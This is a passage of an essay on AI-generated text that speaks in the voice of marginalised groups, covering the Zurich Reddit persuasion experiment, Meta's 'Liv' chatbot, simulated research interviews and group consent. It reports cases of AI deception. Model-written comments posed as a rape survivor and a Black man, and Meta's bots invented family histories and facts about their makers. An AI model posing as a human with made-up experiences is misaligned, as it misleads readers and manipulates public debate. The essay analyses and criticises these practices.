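The researchers left out posts that users later deleted, so these rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had answered by then. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) gives final totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That figure probably understates how persuasive the comments were, because many users never saw them. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, according to Ho's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

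Some of the comments claimed experiences that nobody had had. *META*, the moderators' announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. The comment about rape is written as a man who was 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him, and it compares this with violent rape: "No, it's not the same experience". Anyone could make that comparison as an argument, but it carries extra weight coming from a survivor because readers assume he knows from experience, and this survivor was invented.

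In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% adopted an identity and 64.7% claimed authority from personal experience. The language model Llama 3.3 70B assigned these labels, so the figures are approximate. Because the identities also include professions, the share of comments written as if by members of marginalised groups must be lower than 42.9%, perhaps much lower. Still, claims of personal experience were clearly routine in the comments.

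The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but this is weaker evidence that the deception worked than it sounds. In their announcement, the moderators had to reassure users that the forum's Rule 3 didn't stop them discussing the fake accounts in that thread, which suggests that accusing someone of being a bot normally risked breaking the rules. Still, most people may well have been fooled. Persona prompts easily produce first-person pronouns and family topics, which readers associate with human authors, according to research cited in *I understand your perspective* (2026), another study of persuasion on this forum.

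The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is testing them, so an experiment that asked for consent couldn't show what a malicious operator might achieve. They added that a person had checked every comment for harm, that users of this forum ask for opposing arguments, and that their 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible on a forum that gets 7,000.

The point about realism has some merit. A laboratory study can't fully reproduce an unsuspecting forum, and neither can the moderators' preferred alternative, OpenAI's tests on a downloaded copy of the forum's data. But while the need for secrecy is a reason to hide that a model wrote the arguments, it doesn't explain why the model had to pose as a rape survivor. The researchers could have banned invented experiences and still measured how persuasive generated arguments are. To measure how much false testimony adds,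 they needed to compare comments with and without it, and none of their three conditions did that.

A single false account may be a large share of what male survivors say in a given thread, so comparing a dozen comments with a total of 7,000 doesn't show that the number was negligible. Human review doesn't help much either, because it makes a researcher responsible for the rape comment without supplying anyone who had the experience. A person who knowingly approves an invented story for readers to believe is closer to a liar than to a ghostwriter.

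The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. By then the moderators had filed an ethics complaint with the university. They objected that nobody had asked them, and that the researchers had profiled users and switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without returning to the ethics commission. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and asked the university for an apology, an internal review, stronger oversight and help in preventing publication.

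The university replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator and would review such studies more strictly, but had no power to block publication. It also considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The bioethicist Samia Hurst is stricter, saying in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants must know about potential risks "even if those risks are low".

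Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. Its ethics committee had earlier called the plan exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules.

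In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots and, if they don't, whether the forum can do its job. One reader commented below the article that they would stop changing their mind online if they couldn't tell whether a "single Black parent" was real. This is an example of the loss of credit described above, but it is only one anonymous comment, and such experiments make anonymous comments harder to trust.

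### Liv, a labelled character

Meta created 28 AI characters for Instagram and Facebook in 2023, including Liv, whose profile was labelled "AI managed by Meta", according to WHDH's *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*. Small watermarks identified the photos of Liv's "children" as generated. But the profile also described Liv as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller".

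The character attracted little attention until a Meta executive spoke about plans for more AI accounts. The columnist Karen Attiah then chatted with it and published much of the exchange in *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (The Washington Post, 2025). When Attiah asked how Liv celebrated its African American heritage, the reply listed Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, fried chicken and collard greens. Attiah called this "digital blackface", a term for non-Black people's use of Black speech, images and stereotypes online.

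Part of Attiah's complaint is about accuracy, and a better model might avoid the fried chicken, but another part would apply however much the model improved. Liv's backstory included a Black father from Georgia when it chatted with Attiah and an Italian American childhood when it chatted with a white journalist. Attiah argues that fictional characters have a consistent core, whereas Liv became whatever seemed likely to keep each user talking. She also objects that companies profit from imitating Black people while Black creators remain underpaid. She later said "I would prefer humans" in NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'*.

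The most widely repeated part of the chat was about Liv's creators. Asked about their diversity, the bot described a team of ten white men, a white woman and an Asian man, led by a "Dr. Rachel Kim". It later said that its existence "currently perpetuates harm". Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* repeated the remarks about the team and attributed them to the bot.

These statements are not evidence about who built Liv, because a sceptical question about diversity is likely to produce a confession about a mostly white team, whoever was on the team. Another of Meta's characters, "Grandpa Brian", told a CNN reporter that its makers had based it on interviews with retirees at a New York charity. GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* reports that the charity doesn't exist.

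Attiah warned readers not to take the bot's output as fact. But the column also says that Liv "said the quiet part out loud" about catering to white audiences, which treats the output as a leak from inside Meta. The team may have had no Black members. If so, the bot's statement was true but, like Fred's story about Barney, gave no basis for knowledge. A journalist would still need to ask someone who worked there.

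The bot's admissions of fault are equally empty. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can produce the form of an apology without being the kind of agent that can apologise. When Attiah pointed out the two family histories, the bot replied that the Italian one was false and that it had now reclaimed its "actual identity". Questioning a witness can bring out the truth, but Attiah's questioning only led the bot to generate a third story.

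Meta's reply didn't address the criticism. A spokesperson told Engadget (*Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong*) that the accounts "were managed by humans" and part of an early experiment. Meta said it was removing them because a bug had stopped people from blocking them. In its statement, Meta didn't name anyone who had chosen a Black queer mother as a character or could explain why, and NPR received no response to its questions.

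### What a label can and cannot repair

If the Zurich accounts had been reliably labelled as generated, readers would have known that no survivor was speaking and could have judged the arguments on their merits. Labels would also protect real speakers. In the example of 700 human accounts and 300 generated ones, labelling all 300 would restore readers' confidence in the 700 human ones to 90%.

Partial labelling makes the unlabelled generated accounts more believable, because readers will take the missing label as a sign that a person wrote them. If posters label 200 of the 300 generated accounts, 630 of the other 800 accounts are true, so readers' confidence in those 800 should rise from 63% to 79%. That higher confidence also extends to the 100 false accounts that were generated but not labelled. A labelling rule therefore helps most where operators are honest, unlike those behind covert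 influence campaigns.

Even an accurate label may have little effect on what people believe. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), report that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. It is reasonable for readers to find a labelled argument just as persuasive, but it would be a mistake to believe a labelled story of abuse just as readily, because the label removes the main reason to believe that the abuse happened. Experiments would have to test invented life stories separately to find out whether readers make that mistake.

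Liv's label worked for Attiah, who knew from the start that it was a bot, but it didn't remove the stereotypes, the shifting family history or the use of a Black queer identity to attract users. It also didn't stop people from treating the bot's remarks about its creators as inside information. "AI managed by Meta" identifies the source of the text but not which statements have any basis.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules aren't enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility. They also suggest that future guidelines explicitly prohibit impersonating identities in places where people debate. Such a ban would address a contradiction that labels don't resolve, where text beginning "As a Black man" appears below a notice that no person is speaking.

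More specific labels would help as well. Readers learn much more from "Combined from five interviews, with each event checked" than from "AI-generated", and a story produced from a persona prompt could carry a note that its events are invented. In many cases it would be better to drop the first person. A generated summary could report that blind forum users describe drivers who leave when they see a guide dog, and link to those users' posts. The council officer could then follow the link, find the man who waited in the rain and ask him which firm it was.

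## Who may speak for a group, and whose consent is needed

Accurate, clearly labelled text in the voice of a blind passenger could still anger blind passengers, because someone else decided what one of them would say. Writers argued about this long before language models. "The Problem of Speaking for Others", a 1991 essay by the philosopher Linda Alcoff, opens with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about Native women's lives in the first person. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over", saying that her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

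The complaint against Cameron was about who fills the space for Native women's stories, so more careful research wouldn't have answered it. The writers could settle it because they knew whom to ask to make room. A model can't make room in this way, and the people who could withdraw its text may be hard to find.

### Alcoff's case against keeping quiet

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), a set of teaching notes on Alcoff's essay, separates two claims behind the unease about speaking for others. One is that a speaker's location, meaning her position in society, affects both the meaning and the truth of what she says. The other is that privileged people have often worsened the oppression of less privileged people by speaking for them. Another of the essay's opening cases is President George H. W. Bush, who announced in 1989 that the voice of the Panamanian people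 had spoken and then planned an invasion of Panama.

It is easy to accept that a statement's meaning depends on who says it. "We can manage without interpreters" is a complaint about bad interpreters if a deaf patient says it, and a budget cut if a hospital manager does. Alcoff extends this to truth by arguing that truth depends on meaning and meaning depends on context. But that shows only that listeners need to know who is speaking to understand the claim. Once they understand it, whether it is true doesn't depend on who made it. Even this weaker version is a problem for stand-in text, because a persona prompt produces text that sounds like a patient but doesn't come from anyone in a patient's position, and readers interpret it as if it did.

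Alcoff rejects the proposal that people should speak only for themselves or their own group. Groups have no clear boundaries, so it is unclear whether, for example, a hearing woman raised by deaf parents may speak about deaf families. Some people can't speak for themselves where it matters, and declining to speak for them may be a way of avoiding criticism. Even people who speak only about their own lives affect how others see similar lives.

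These reasons give little support to stand-ins, because someone who stops generating first-person text can still speak in their own name. A charity, for example, can report that interpreters often fail to turn up. Alcoff would still object, because she thinks speaking *about* people raises the same problem as speaking *for* them, since both involve deciding who they are. She is right that a third-person report can distort just as badly, but its readers know whose interpretation they are getting and where to complain.

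Alcoff proposes that anyone about to speak for others ask why they want to speak, how their own position affects what they are saying, to whom they are accountable for it, and what effect their words are likely to have. A model could generate fluent answers to all four questions, but they are useful only to someone who might decide not to speak, so the person to ask is whoever writes the prompt.

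### How an audience creates a spokesperson

Alcoff's questions are mainly for speakers, whereas the philosopher Wendy Salkin pays more attention to audiences in *Speaking for Others* (2024). She studies informal political representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for others on public matters although they were not chosen through an election or other formal procedure. Greta Thunberg is one, and so is a woman who complains to the council about her own street if the councillors treat her as speaking for all her neighbours.

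Salkin lists four ways an audience can give someone the role of speaking for a group. The audience may attribute the speaker's statements to the group, treat the speaker as a credible source about its members, rely on the speaker's word for what the members want, or invite the speaker to stand in for them. The speaker needn't claim the role, want it or know about it.

Salkin's definition covers only people and groups of people, but an audience can treat generated text in much the same way. A council officer who reads 50 generated posts and then reports that "blind residents want cheaper taxis" has attributed the posts to blind residents and relied on them for what residents want, even though the software company may have claimed only to sell a research tool. Other users want audiences to take generated text as a group's own views. Anna Charlton relays an example from the Indigenous rights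 lawyer Terri Janke of campaigners using AI-generated "Indigenous characters" to lobby for No votes in a referendum.

Salkin argues that an audience should treat someone as a group's voice only if it has reason to think the person knows enough, is willing to speak for the group, and has or would have the group's authorisation. The audience must also have dealt with any standing presumption against treating the person this way. A bare persona prompt does badly on all these conditions. The evidence on accuracy gives little reason to think the model knows enough, it is doubtful that a model can be willing in the relevant sense, and the officer hasn't asked any blind residents what they would authorise.

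Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, object that an earlier version of Salkin's account gives audiences too much power. If an audience could make someone a spokesperson just by treating them as one, officials could obtain a community's consent by talking only to members who would give it. On their view, speaking for a group requires authority from the group, an intention to speak for it, and an audience that recognises both.

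The two accounts are closer than this suggests, because Salkin also thinks only an authorised representative can make concessions that bind the group. In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly" and promised white southerners the patient help of Black Americans. Washington had great influence, whether or not he had the authority to make promises on their behalf. Generated text could likewise influence a council's taxi policy without committing any blind resident to it.

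Townsend and Lupin also distinguish speaking *as* a member of a group, which expresses a member's perspective, from speaking *for* the group. A persona prompt asks only for a member's perspective, but audiences easily take the answer as the group's view, even when the speaker is a real person. Townsend and Lupin cite interviews with Aboriginal civil servants in Australia. One, given the pseudonym Jay, kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves, yet they took whatever he said as the Aboriginal view. He eventually met such questions with a "blank face", whereas a model with a persona prompt will usually answer them.

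### Authorisation, accountability and the power to object

A group can have three kinds of control over whoever speaks in its name. Authorisation is the group's permission, given beforehand, to speak for it. Accountability requires speakers to explain what they said and bear the consequences. The power to object lets members contest a statement and get it corrected or stopped. A group can have one kind of control without the others. For example, a charity authorised by a deaf association may still ignore every complaint. A newspaper may correct its errors the same day even though the group never authorised it to speak.

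Responsibility for a generated interview could lie with the model, its operator (the organisation that runs it) or the person who wrote the prompt.

| | Authorisation | Accountability | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nobody could hold it to a promise made for the group | It has no job or savings to lose | It can generate an apology but can't withdraw published text by apologising |
| Operator | The group can grant it | Courts, regulators, customers and the press can apply pressure | It can correct the text or shut the project down |
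| Prompt writer | The group can grant it for a particular text | Readers can demand answers if they know the name | The writer can revise or retract the text |

When a Deaf association "authorises a model", it is authorising people to publish the model's output in the association's name, much as it might approve a press officer's draft. This arrangement fails when the operator blames the model, the model's developer blames the prompt, and the prompt's author is anonymous. A simple precaution is to publish the text with a named person's contact details and a deadline for replying to complaints, which would give deaf readers some power to object even if nobody had authorised the text.

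### Unelected human advocates

Supporters of stand-ins can reply that human advocates rarely have a mandate either. Nobody elected Greta Thunberg, and many charities speak for disabled people without asking their permission. If advocates needed a mandate, some groups would have no public voice.

Salkin's book strongly supports this reply. Informal representatives can voice interests that elected politicians neglect and show scattered people that they share a problem. Salkin is equally clear that an advocate may misdescribe the group, draw attention to herself, or displace members better suited to the role. One of Salkin's examples is the rock singer Bono, who campaigned on poverty and AIDS in Africa. The columnist George Monbiot objected that world leaders took Bono to speak for poor Africans and so never asked poor Africans themselves.

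So the objection to generated text can't be that nobody elected it. On Salkin's account, whether an unelected advocate is tolerable depends on how she treats the people she represents. She has to consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism, tolerate their dissent and use her influence against their oppression. W. E. B. Du Bois could attack Washington's concessions in public, and other leaders could compete with Washington for the same audience. Nobody can argue like that with a simulated patient, although they can argue with the hospital that generated her. A hospital that consults deaf patients, publishes their criticisms and changes the text could meet more of these duties than Bono did.

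Salkin also allows that an outsider is sometimes the better representative. The possible reasons include:

- the forum excludes members;
- speaking would be too great a burden on them;
- the audience would unfairly disbelieve them;
- they have asked for an outsider;
- speaking would expose them to serious harm.

The points about burden and exposure closely resemble the arguments for using models to spare people distress and protect their privacy. These points are reasons for letting an outsider speak, but they don't explain why the outsider should pretend to be deaf, since a hearing colleague could speak openly as a hearing person.

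Salkin adds a further restriction for groups whose oppressors justified their treatment by calling them incapable of governing themselves, as has happened to many disabled people. Salkin sets a strong presumption against outsiders who speak for such a group without deferring to it. They can rebut it only if the group has authorised them and they are actively in conversation with its members. An operator could meet these conditions, but talking to members would take up time that generating the text was supposed to save.

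### Nineteen researchers interview a model

Kapania and colleagues' study shows what researchers notice when they interview a language model in place of a person who might object. Between March and June 2024, 19 researchers each brought an anonymised transcript from one of their own interview studies. They gave GPT-4-turbo a description of a comparable participant, then interviewed it for 30 to 45 minutes, adapting their original questions as they went. Together they wrote 44 sets of instructions and had 179 exchanges with the model. Their research topics included gig work, older people's technology and social media creators.

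Most of the researchers began as sceptics and were surprised. One who had interviewed older people found that the model's text about having no say over routines in a care home closely matched what they had told him. Another found no "atrocious factual errors" and criticised her own work as well. She had recruited participants through social media so, like the model, she may have missed people who spend little time online.

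As the conversations went on, the researchers became less impressed. Kapania and colleagues group their objections into six limits:

1. The answers lacked tangible people, places and events. A simulated gig worker mentioned an "unsafe neighborhood", which was too vague for studying how race and gender affect safety. One researcher remarked, "You can have detail without depth."
2. It was unclear whose view the model was expressing. A simulated employee praised workplace software for benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience.
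3. The researcher's own assumptions gained influence, since she invented the participant and could rerun the prompt until the answers suited her.
4. The people represented lost the chance to consent, refuse or influence the study.
5. Communities' own perspectives disappeared behind stock themes. A simulated Black artist spoke of representation and freedom in a way that one researcher thought wouldn't resonate with a Black artist in the American Southeast.
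6. The practice could discredit interview research by suggesting that a machine does the same job faster, and could damage communities' trust in researchers.

One researcher compared a model's responses to two prompts about students admitted to elite American universities. When the prompt gave no background, the model described a student with ample resources, strong family support and trouble balancing deadlines. When the prompt described a low-income Latina from Texas, the model portrayed her community mainly in terms of what it lacked. The first response also assumed that admission simply rewards merit, an idea the researcher's real participants had been challenging.

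This is weak evidence about how often models make such mistakes. The researchers knew they were talking to a machine, most had doubts beforehand, and nobody tested whether they could tell its answers from a person's without being told. All 19 researchers worked in the United States. The study's instructions also called for "detailed, non-generic responses", which probably helps explain why the answers averaged 357 words and sometimes exhausted the reader.

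Not all of the six limits depend on the model's quality. A better model could describe a particular street at a particular time and avoid clichés about Black artists, but it would not give people back the chance to refuse, and its greater realism might make it more tempting to stop asking them.

### What refusal does

Real participants often challenge an interviewer's assumptions and wording. One researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers very little information, but some drivers told her they had all they needed about their work history. Students interviewed about remote learning had their own terms for what had gone wrong, and the researcher adopted them. The language model mostly accepted the premise of a question unless it was prompted not to. One researcher said real participants are "not supposed to be a yes man" and compared the model's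 behaviour to improvised comedy, in which performers have to agree with each other.

Participants also withhold information. A gig worker clearly knew more about a sensitive practice than he wanted to discuss, so the researcher learned that the subject was risky without learning the details. An occupational therapist first gave the textbook answer, that staff try not to separate people with dementia from other residents. The interviewer didn't hear until the fourth day that staff do separate them in many activities. By then the therapist had been able to decide how far to trust the interviewer.

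A developer could train a model to challenge false premises and to decline sensitive questions as often as people do. This would make the transcript more realistic and might well improve a rehearsal. But a simulated refusal doesn't protect anyone, and an interviewer can simply run the prompt again. If the model declines a question 80% of the time, the chance that it answers at least once in ten independent attempts is

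1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

A researcher who put the same question to a reluctant gig worker ten times would be harassing him.

A generated answer may also reveal something that real people were keeping to themselves. Kapania and colleagues give the example of workers who use an online community to discuss tactics for resisting their employers. If a model has learned from those posts, a researcher could get the tactics from a simulated worker and publish them, even though every real worker might have refused to explain them. Assistants do decline some requests, but they follow their developer's rules about acceptable content. The workers had no part in writing those rules, which may not cover what they want to keep secret.

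The option to refuse an interview matters even to people who want to talk, since their agreement means something partly because they could have said no. One researcher said of trans people, "I wanna talk, I wanna be heard." Some participants agree because they hope to change the result. A simulated trans patient might ask for the same change in healthcare as a real one, but no real patient would have had the chance to press for it.

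### The surrogate effect

Kapania and colleagues explain these losses with the surrogate effect, a concept from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's 2019 book *Surrogate Humanity*. The effect arises when people present a technology as a stand-in that frees humans from lowly work, while hiding the people it depends on. For instance, a robot cleaner may seem to work by itself although someone far away corrects its mistakes.

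In a simulated interview, the model takes the participant's place, so she no longer shapes the research. The transcript shows a single articulate interviewee, which hides other people's labour, including that of the people who wrote the training text and the often badly paid workers who label data and moderate content.

The point about hidden labour is sound but applies to nearly every use of a language model, including a deaf woman's use of one to polish an email. Stand-ins differ from most other uses because they displace the people they represent. Kapania and colleagues compare them with disability simulations, in which designers try to experience a disabled person's life, for instance by wearing a blindfold. Disability scholars have long objected that these exercises give a reductive picture of disabled life. A designer who has spent an hour in a blindfold has mostly learned what it is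 like to be newly blind and not yet used to it, and may feel less need to consult someone who has used a cane for 20 years. Kapania and colleagues want designers to follow the disability movement's rule of "nothing about us without us".

### Three separate consents

The question of whether a stand-in has "consent" is too vague, because at least three sets of people might give or refuse it, and permission from one set doesn't count as permission from the others.

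The people whose posts trained the model could consent to that use of their words, but usually nobody asked them. Kapania and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI signed contracts with Reddit for access to its posts, so the platform agreed even if the posters didn't know. They also cite a 2018 survey in which many Twitter users said researchers shouldn't use their tweets without explicit permission. OpenAI argues that training on publicly available material is fair use under copyright law. A court ruling in its favour would establish only that the company didn't need permission.

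Permission to train a model on someone's writing should specify the purpose. A blind blogger might happily let a model learn grammar or medicine from her posts and still refuse to help it pose as a blind woman. That distinction matters even though, as defenders can object, a novelist may learn from blind people's blogs without asking for their consent. Kapania and colleagues borrow an account of *voluntary* consent from the ethicist Tom Beauchamp, which requires that a person has actually authorised something and not merely received information about it. A sentence in a website's terms of service falls well short of such authorisation.

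When a hospital generates interviews with deaf patients, the patients it would otherwise have invited lose a fee and a chance to influence the service. A hospital with a patient list can ask them whether they want to take part, but a patient's refusal doesn't entitle it to invent her answers. Without a list, the hospital can't identify the people it is replacing, so it can't claim their consent. Participants who agree to a long interview so that a model can simulate them consent only for themselves, not for other deaf patients.

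The group's reputation and interests are also at stake, even if every blogger and every patient has signed a consent form. Suppose ten blind people sell their life stories to a company that uses the stories to generate 10,000 simulated blind customers. All ten chose freely, but the product will affect how shops and councils see everyone else who is blind, and individual consent forms give those people no way to object.

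The 2026 disputes over AI influencers and avatars that resemble Black women concern how a character looks, regardless of what it says. If an avatar copies a particular woman's face, she can object as an individual by pointing to the resemblance. Text written as "a Black woman" may not resemble any one person closely enough for her to object on those grounds, in which case the only objection left is on behalf of the group.

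### When members disagree

The members of a group rarely share one opinion. Salkin quotes the political theorist Iris Young, who thought it impossible to find a "single common interest" that overrides all of a constituency's differences. Leaders therefore choose whose interests come first. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organisation, concentrated on voting and dignified treatment in public places. The historian Barbara Ransby notes that these goals had little to do with the lives of destitute sharecroppers, who could barely afford a bus fare even after the buses were desegregated.

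Choosing who speaks for a group is more problematic when outsiders do it. Townsend and Lupin describe consultations about forest projects under a United Nations climate programme. In Uganda, charities divided local people into "communities" of their own devising, such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, and invited representatives whom nobody had authorised to speak for them. In Nigeria, organisers invited villagers whom they considered typical. The communities had a right to be heard, and the organisers could record that they had heard them, even though no one had spoken on the communities' behalf.

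A persona prompt goes further by generating a villager who is meant to be typical. The Nigerian guests could at least have told the organisers that they spoke only for themselves.

A vote by a group's members solves part of the problem of consent. If the 400 members of a Deaf association vote 280 to 120 to let a hospital publish generated patient stories, the association can endorse the project and the hospital can say so. But the vote doesn't bind deaf people outside the association, and it doesn't give permission to use the posts of the 120 members who objected. The stories would also still describe appointments that never happened.

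Many groups, such as queer people or people with depression, have no body that could plausibly consent for all their members. A project involving such a group has to rely on narrower permissions and describe them as such. Readers can check a claim like "Twelve members of this forum approved the text", but not one like "Developed with the blind community".

### Indigenous data governance and the CARE principles

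Indigenous peoples have gone further than most groups in working out how to make such decisions collectively, and they have had reason to. According to the University of British Columbia's *AI Reflections* (2025), researchers long published material about Indigenous people without proper consent, institutions later digitised it, and developers' programs can now collect whatever is openly accessible as training data. Miacel Spotted Elk reports on the news site ICT that some training data also come from governments that undercount or misclassify Indigenous people, for example on death certificates.

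The best-known response is the CARE principles, which Carroll, Garba and colleagues first formally published in 2020 in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. The principles build on work by Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander, and US Indigenous networks. Their name is a reply to FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects on its page *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* that principles like FAIR encourage sharing while ignoring history and differences in power.

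The four principles, as summarised by LINCS, a Canadian data project, can be turned into demands on anyone who wants to generate text in an Indigenous voice:

| Principle | Meaning | Possible demand on a stand-in project |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Data systems should produce fair outcomes for Indigenous peoples | Show what the people represented will gain |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples' authority over their data should have recognition and support | Let their own institutions approve, limit or forbid the use |
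| Responsibility | People working with the data should build respectful relationships and support self-determination | Stay in contact after the text appears |
| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern | Assess harm to the people, not just to individual participants |

The principles also cover later uses of data. Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles* explains that records accompanying a dataset should state where the data came from, why people collected them, and any limits on secondary use, including limits of consent. If such records had always stayed with the data, a developer could have seen that elders had told a story for a school archive and had not agreed to let a chatbot tell it as its own.

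CARE mainly concerns who has the authority to decide which uses a people will accept, not which uses they should accept, so it partly answers the problem of disagreement. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) stresses that where a community has its own rules, those take priority, because they keep institutions accountable to specific rights-holders. Members may still disagree bitterly, but they can do so through their own procedures, and an outsider who approaches members until one agrees has clearly broken the rules.

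The UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* describes the emphasis on collective benefit, ethical responsibility and control as relevant beyond Indigenous data, but applying it to other groups is harder. An Indigenous nation may have a government, a territory and recognised rights to consultation, while blind taxi passengers have a few associations and some forums. A forum's moderators could reasonably set terms for posts there, but they would have no authority over what blind people write on other sites.

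The principles alone also cannot make a company comply. They work best where a community still holds something the company needs, such as recordings that are not online. Once a developer has trained a model on copied material, the community can protest but has much less to bargain with.

### No involvement, consultation or control

A hospital that wants patient stories for staff training could leave deaf patients out, consult them about generated stories, or give them control of the project.

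| | No involvement | Consultation | Control by members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to generate stories | The hospital | The hospital, after hearing patients | Patients |
| Authorisation | None | Only if patients or their association grant it | From the members who take part, within agreed limits |
| Accountability | To managers and regulators | The same, plus a promise to respond | To patients who can end the project |
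| Objections | Complaints after publication | Comments that the hospital may overrule | A veto before publication and a right to withdraw later |

Leaving patients out is defensible for a throwaway exercise, such as testing whether a form has enough space for long answers. If the exercise influences their care, leaving them out raises the same problem as Bono's claim to represent Africans who had not asked him to, with less chance that anyone will dispute it.

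Consultation can correct a great deal if it starts early enough for "don't do this" to be a possible answer. If it starts later, it easily becomes a formality. Bob, another Aboriginal civil servant quoted by Townsend and Lupin, suspected this when his department suddenly wanted Aboriginal staff involved in a plan for Aboriginal communities: "they must be trying to sound like we consulted with Aboriginal people". The work is also tiring, and Kapania and colleagues warn that checking generated versions of one's own life takes time and can be distressing. One of their researchers found a simulated account of experiences like her own "creepy and disingenuous". A hospital should pay for this work and count the hours it takes before claiming that the model saved patients effort.

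If the patients had control, they might reject generated stories and record five real ones instead. They might also keep the model for other tasks, such as translating or shortening accounts they have written. Indigenous technologists are already exploring tools that leave control with the people whose data is used. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* reports on a gathering in Montreal, co-organised by an Indigenous-led research group, where participants discussed how to use AI without giving up control of their data. Giving patients control takes longer, though, and a few confident patients can end up making the decisions. A patients' panel therefore needs limited terms of office and a way for other patients to challenge it, so that it is accountable to the people it speaks for.

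Patients can withdraw their accounts more easily if the hospital keeps them in a separate store and gives the model only the relevant ones each time it writes. When a patient withdraws, the hospital deletes her account from the store, and the model can't use it in later stories. If the hospital instead trains a model on the accounts, deleting a file later doesn't remove what the model learned from it, and retraining without that file may be expensive. The hospital also needs a named person to recall or correct stories already in circulation.

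Withdrawal can also make the remaining material less representative. Suppose 1,000 patients contribute, of whom 300 are critical of the hospital. If half of the critics withdraw because they distrust the hospital, and 10% of the other 700 also withdraw, 150 critics remain among 780 contributors. Their share has fallen from 30% to 19%, and the generated stories will probably sound more contented than the patients are. Refusing to let the critics leave would prevent this fall, but it would take away their control. The patients' panel could instead publish how many people withdrew, along with the reasons of those who agree to share them.
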